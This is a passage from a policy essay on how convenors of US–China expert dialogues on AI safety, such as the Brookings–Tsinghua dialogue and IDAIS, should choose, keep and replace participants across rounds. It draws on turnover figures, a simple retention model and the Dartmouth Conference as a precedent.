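A Chinese sceptic may not have the same value as an American one. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that a hawk's credibility matters most where leaders have to persuade voters. Autocratic leaders have less need to convince the public, so a dove can make peace without a hawk's reputation. In some autocracies senior colleagues can remove the leader, but they know foreign affairs well and don't need a hawk to tell them whether a deal is safe. Goldfien's examples are the end of the Cold War, when the hawkish Ronald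 Reagan dealt with the dovish Mikhail Gorbachev, and the peace between Egypt and Israel, made by the dovish Anwar Sadat and the hawkish Menachem Begin.

If Goldfien is right, the most useful list could combine respected American sceptics with committed Chinese supporters of cooperation, provided those supporters had good access to the leadership. But his theory is about national leaders, and he tested it on two cases in which peace was made. Those cases can't show how often the same combination of leaders fails.

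Goldfien's argument depends on a leader's senior colleagues already knowing what the leader knows, but officials in Beijing who did not attend a private meeting with American AI researchers have to rely on those who did, much as officials in Washington do. A favourable report from a Chinese expert who had expected a trap should therefore still impress them, although nobody seems to have tested this on Chinese officials.

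Goldfien's account also gives the American convenor an argument to use when a Chinese host objects to a sceptical American guest. Gorbachev and Sadat understood that a hawk could win support at home for an agreement when a dove might not. A Chinese host who wants an idea to survive in Washington has the same reason to accept a guest whom Washington's sceptics trust. The American convenor could offer to accept an equally awkward Chinese participant in return.

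## Keeping and replacing participants across rounds

A sceptic who attends one meeting forms only a first impression, but after three more she can tell officials whether the people she met did what they said they would. Most of the main AI dialogues meet repeatedly, so convenors must decide after each round whom to bring back and whom to replace. Guest and colleagues point out that high turnover lets more people meet one another, while repeated contact between the same people builds stronger relationships. They expect the right balance to vary by case.

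### What returning participants bring

Returning participants have already argued over terms, so a group that has spent an afternoon finding out what each side means by "meaningful human control" can use the phrase at the next meeting without stopping to define it.

Returning participants also remember earlier rounds. In the US–China nuclear dialogue, Americans who had attended for years could see how much participation by officers from China's missile force had increased. Minutes record some of this history, but under the Chatham House norm they usually omit who said what, which is often the most informative part.

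When the same people attend repeatedly, they can also check one another's reports. Suppose a Chinese participant says in the spring that a ministry is drafting rules on AI agents, and the ministry publishes them in the autumn. An American who heard the remark now has a reason to believe that participant's next report, and can explain that reason to an official in Washington. If the rules never appear, the American can ask what happened at the next meeting and may still learn something.

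### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The AI dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy is the best current example of continuity. Members of both delegations described its history at a public Brookings event in 2025, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*.

Chris Meserole, who helped to launch it from Brookings, traced the idea to about 2018. AI systems had recently beaten the best human players at Go, and people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race. The two countries had little trust in each other and hardly communicated about the subject. Meserole was also thinking of nuclear arms control, where useful norms had emerged between two countries before spreading to others.

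In July 2019 the Tsinghua centre held a session on AI governance at the World Peace Forum, an annual conference in Beijing. Xiao Qian recalled that Brookings then approached the centre's chairperson, Fu Ying, about a bilateral dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place that October. The Minderoo Foundation, set up by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, has supported the series.

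By January 2025 the two teams had held 11 rounds, about one every six months. The series began in Trump's first presidency, continued under Biden and reached its seventh year in Trump's second. Colin Kahl, who had led the American delegation for about two years by then, called the teams "consistent". Meserole had taken part in all 11 rounds, even after leaving Brookings to run the Frontier Model Forum. His case suggests that a convenor should not automatically drop people who change jobs, although a new employer may change what they can say.

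Before the first rounds, each side sent the other memos explaining how it understood various topics. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If each country believes that the other doesn't understand the dangers, both have a reason to cut corners to keep up. From the memos, each delegation learned that its counterparts did understand the dangers. The group published nothing about the dialogue for the first few years, which he thought reduced the pressure.

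The pandemic then forced the dialogue online. Meserole said the group benefited from relationships its members had already formed in person, partly over dinner. They could have met only a few times, since the first round was in October 2019 and travel between the two countries largely stopped early in 2020. Even a little personal contact may therefore have helped a good deal, although we can't know how a group of strangers would have managed.

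The dialogue's main published product is a joint glossary of AI terms. Participants realised early on that they lacked shared definitions and set up a working group on terminology. Xiao said they were encouraged by the glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion. Brookings and Tsinghua released the AI glossary in August 2024, almost five years after the first round. Dong Ting, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre who worked on it, said the group was trying to understand why the two sides defined terms differently as well as to agree on wording.

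Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming centre at Stanford's Hoover Institution, designed scenarios for the dialogue. She began with short hypothetical cases and later ran games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. She wrote the cases so that either country could have caused the accident. Sometimes the Chinese side proposed the scenarios, and she learned what each side feared most from how their choices differed.

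At the event, Kahl also said that the participants had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions before Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in November 2024. Forrest went further and credited the glossary with the leaders' endorsement. The glossary was published only three months before the summit, which is weak support for his claim. Officials could have heard about the discussions earlier, but the leaders' statement has several other plausible explanations.

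After more than five years of dialogue, Ryan Hass of Brookings still found the Chinese participants more doubtful about when, or whether, AI would match human abilities across the board. Dong Ting attributed this partly to different philosophical traditions and partly to Chinese companies' focus on practical uses. Members of a stable group can evidently still disagree after years together, at least on a question that neither government has settled.

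Xiao believed that the dialogue had met its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding and trust among the experts. Xiao also admitted that tension between the governments had limited its progress, and that each new round of sanctions made meetings harder. In his 2026 conversation with Hass, R. David Edelman described the relationship between the governments during the dialogue as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". The two views are compatible, since the experts may trust one another while their governments do not.

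In the same conversation, published by Brookings, Hass described progress over seven years as "very jagged". Some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then the dialogue became much more productive. If he is right, a convenor who replaces half the group after one dull meeting may lose the people who would have made the next one useful. But convenors could also use this reasoning to justify keeping a group that will never achieve anything. Before any round disappoints, they could write down what they would count as progress over the next three, such as an agreed definition or a jointly run exercise, and change the membership if none of it happens.

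### Who signs again at IDAIS

IDAIS has a looser membership and publishes the names of its signatories, so its turnover is easier to measure. CHAI listed 19 people who signed the Oxford statement in 2023. The table compares them with the names IDAIS gives for the next three meetings. "Signed before" means a person had signed at least one earlier statement.

| Meeting | Signatories | Signed before | Share |
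|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 19 | 0 | 0% |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 11 | 46% |
| Venice, 2024 | 31 | 16 | 52% |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 21 | 66% |

Tsinghua University reports that all four founders signed the London statement of April 2026, but otherwise mentions only "numerous other" researchers, so a share cannot be calculated.

The rise in returning signatories may overstate how closed the group is becoming. Part of it is almost automatic, because the number of people who had signed an earlier statement grew from 19 before the Beijing meeting to 47 before Shanghai. The share of one meeting's signatories who also signed the next statement is a better measure. That share changed little, at 58 per cent from Oxford to Beijing, 63 per cent from Beijing to Venice and 58 per cent from Venice to Shanghai. The four statements had 58 different signatories in total.

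Counting the organisers' staff also raises the share of people who had signed before. Without staff from the Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI, that share falls to 41 per cent in Beijing, 54 per cent in Venice and 61 per cent in Shanghai.

A meeting's signatories can differ from its attendees. Gu (2025), in *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*, reports that Bengio signed the Shanghai meeting's statement but joined remotely. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended but does not appear among the signatories. In Venice, some policy experts joined only after the scientists had drafted the statement. Officials at these meetings generally don't sign, so outsiders can't tell whether the same ones keep coming.

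The published lists also differ. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* names Zhang Ya-Qin as a convenor in Venice, but the list used for the table omits him. A second version of the IDAIS list, which labels each person by meeting, includes Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song. It also lists Conor McGurk of the Safe AI Forum as a signatory in Oxford and Beijing. With these changes, 48 per cent of signatories in Beijing and 58 per cent in Venice had signed before.

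If Zhang counts as a Venice signatory, seven of the original 19 signed all four statements. They are the four founders, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and two organisers, Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide. If everyone had been equally likely to drop out at the rates above, only four or five would have signed all four. IDAIS therefore has a small core that almost always returns and a larger group with high turnover.

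Some turnover may have had little to do with the organisers' preferences. One to three people from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed each of the first three statements, but nobody from the academy signed the Shanghai statement. The US government put the academy on its Entity List in March 2025, between the Venice and Shanghai meetings. The listing may explain the absence, but so may scheduling conflicts or the choice of a rival laboratory as host.

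### How many people to bring back

A small calculation shows how quickly a group changes. Suppose a dialogue has 20 seats and seven rounds, and 80 per cent of the people at each round return for the next. Everyone is equally likely to leave, those who leave do not come back, and a newcomer fills each empty seat.

If each of seven rounds has 20 participants and 80 per cent return each time, about 26 per cent of the first group (0.8⁶), or five people, are still present at the last round. Four newcomers join at each round after the first, so 44 people take part in total. If only 60 per cent return each time, eight newcomers join at each later round, about 5 per cent of the first group remain, which is one person, and 68 people take part in total.

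A convenor can ease the trade-off between keeping people who remember earlier rounds and bringing in new ones by reserving only some seats for regular participants. For example, six people could attend every round while the other 14 seats go to specialists, some of whom return.

| Arrangement | First group present at round seven | People who have taken part |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 seats, 80% return | 26% | 44 |
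| All 20 seats, 60% return | 5% | 68 |
| Core of six, 80% of specialists return | 48% | 37 |
| Core of six, 60% of specialists return | 33% | 54 |
| Core of six, no specialists return | 30% | 104 |

Over seven meetings of 20 people, a fixed core of six with 60 per cent of specialists returning each time keeps more of the original participants than giving everyone an 80 per cent chance of returning (33 per cent against 26). It also involves more people (54 against 44). Even if the convenor replaces every specialist each time, 30 per cent of the original participants remain, and 104 people attend in total.

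The last row looks better than it should because the table counts people but not relationships. If ten Americans and ten Chinese attend, there are 100 possible pairs across the two delegations. If 80 per cent of each side return, 64 of those pairs (8 × 8) met at the previous round. At 60 per cent, only 36 did. With a core of three from each country and no returning specialists, the number is nine. The core members would know one another well, but every specialist would spend much of the meeting getting to know the other participants.

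With a core of six and 60 per cent of specialists returning, about 52 of the 100 pairs met at the previous round. That is a reasonable starting point for a dialogue that needs both trust and current technical knowledge. A dialogue meant mainly to spread concern about AI safety among many people could replace more of its specialists, and one negotiating the wording of a glossary should replace fewer. Real groups will not lose exactly the same share each time, and people who leave sometimes return, as four of the Shanghai signatories did after missing at least one statement on the first version of the list.

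### What continuity costs

Someone who has attended every round of a dialogue may still have outdated knowledge of AI. When the Brookings–Tsinghua teams first met, a program that played Go was a natural example of alarming progress. By 2026 the urgent questions included AI agents that break into computer systems, and someone who was well informed in 2019 could know little about how such agents work. A convenor can ask members what they have tested, written or advised on in the past year, and replace anyone whose answers are all about earlier rounds.

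Former officials also lose access when administrations change. Including people from both American parties gives the core group less access at any one time but makes the group less likely to lose it suddenly.

A stable group may also become closed. Fu Ying chaired the Tsinghua centre when its dialogue with Brookings began and later signed IDAIS statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Xiao, who has been in the Brookings dialogue from the start, was also a delegate to the digital economy dialogue in October 2025. Meserole sits on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* with several IDAIS founders. Each of them is a good candidate, and they can carry ideas between series. But their agreement can be less independent than it looks, as can agreement among eminent scientists.

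The Tsinghua centre found one way to widen its team without losing continuity. Xiao said the centre had a pool of nearly 30 experts who could not all attend every round but contributed in other ways and met among themselves to discuss new developments. Those meetings let someone miss two rounds and come back well informed. An American convenor could do the same with only a few video calls a year. A pool chosen by the host alone can still be narrow, so each convenor should know who is in the other's.

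### The Dartmouth Conference

The Dartmouth Conference is the longest-running precedent for keeping a group together. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, organised the first meeting of prominent Americans and Soviets at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in October 1960, with President Eisenhower's encouragement. The third meeting, in Massachusetts, coincided with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the participants decided to continue the meeting.

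The early delegations included writers, other public figures and people with political contacts. Some Americans, such as the banker David Rockefeller, became regulars. On the Soviet side, Georgy Arbatov, the head of Moscow's institute for the study of the United States and Canada, became a leading member. The Kettering Foundation, an American research organization, later took over as the main sponsor, which gave the series an institutional memory that did not depend on Cousins.

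Large conferences met too rarely to work through a difficult subject. In 1981, when relations were very poor after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the conference set up smaller task forces to meet between its sessions, including one on arms control and one on regional conflicts. Harold Saunders, who had just stepped down as the State Department's senior official for the Middle East, became co-chair of the regional task force. His first Soviet counterpart was Yevgeny Primakov, who then ran an institute of Asian and Middle Eastern studies. The task force met about every six months for much of the 1980s.

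Saunders later argued that these repeated meetings let the group do things that single meetings could not. Questions left open at one meeting became the agenda for the next. Members learned how the other side reasoned and why it cared about particular places. They moved from accusing each other to analysing problems, and eventually to working on them together. He developed this experience into a general method he called sustained dialogue.

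The clearest test came after the Soviet collapse, when civil war broke out in Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic, in 1992. American and Russian members of the regional task force, who had spent a decade discussing conflicts in which their countries backed opposing sides, decided to bring the Tajik factions together. The first meeting took place in Moscow in March 1993, about a year before official United Nations peace talks began. Several Tajik participants later joined the official negotiations, and the parties signed a peace agreement in 1997.

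Strangers from Washington and Moscow probably could not have organised that so quickly, so the case is good evidence that continuity can create a working team. It is weaker evidence that the team brought peace, because Russia and Iran also pressed the two sides to settle, and the Taliban's capture of Kabul in 1996 alarmed both countries. Much of the record comes from people who were involved, and the Kettering Foundation co-published the most detailed history, James Voorhees's *Dialogue Sustained* (2002).

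The Dartmouth core also needed replacements. Primakov moved to other posts, eventually becoming Russia's foreign minister and then prime minister, and other Russian scholars replaced him as co-chair. The task force continued after he left because it still had Saunders, who stayed for decades, and members who knew how it worked.

### Succession

A convenor can prepare for departures by giving specialists a fixed term, perhaps three rounds, and stating it in the first invitation. When the term ends, nobody has to explain why a specialist was not invited back, and the convenor can still extend the term of someone useful. Core members need a longer term, but with a review after each change of government. Both convenors should agree on changes to the core, so that a host cannot remove the other side's sceptics.

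Core members should also leave one at a time. Suppose the convenor of the 20-seat dialogue replaces one of the six core members at rounds three, five and seven. Each new core member then joins five people who have attended at least two rounds. If 60 per cent of specialists return, about 18 per cent of the first group is still present at round seven, compared with 33 per cent if the core doesn't change. But little knowledge of earlier rounds is lost, because the newcomers learned from the people they will eventually replace. If three core members from one country leave together, its delegation may have to relearn how the other side behaves.

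Working groups are a good way to bring in younger people. Dong Ting joined the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue's terminology group in September 2023, and by January 2025 was speaking for the Tsinghua team at a public event. Helping to draft a glossary gives a junior researcher more standing to speak than attending as a guest. The task also gives a Chinese employer a specific reason to approve travel, and much of the drafting can be done online between meetings. New members should still attend an in-person round early, because Meserole credited the dialogue's survival online partly to relationships formed face to face.

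Younger participants may also know more about current systems than senior members do. The doctoral student who signed the first IDAIS statement in 2023 also signed in Venice and Shanghai, so the series now has an early-career participant with experience of several rounds. Participants like this should brief officials alongside the senior members before replacing them.

Entering government is a good reason for a participant to leave. The dialogue gains a reader in government who knows its history, which outweighs the loss of a member. A serving official who stays turns a Track II dialogue into a Track 1.5 one, so the convenor should agree with participants in advance that anyone who takes office gives up the seat. The convenor should tell the Chinese delegation about the appointment before it becomes public. Members who spoke frankly to a private scholar may worry about what the new official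 will do with their remarks, and a written reminder that the confidentiality rule still applies would help.

Each core member should have a named deputy with similar knowledge who has attended at least one round. For a former Pentagon official, that might be another former defence official from the other political party. The Chinese convenor should name deputies too, allowing time for travel approval. If a core member leaves the dialogue to join government, the dialogue can invite them back when they leave office, but the deputy should keep the seat until another opens. Otherwise, people may be reluctant to serve as deputies.
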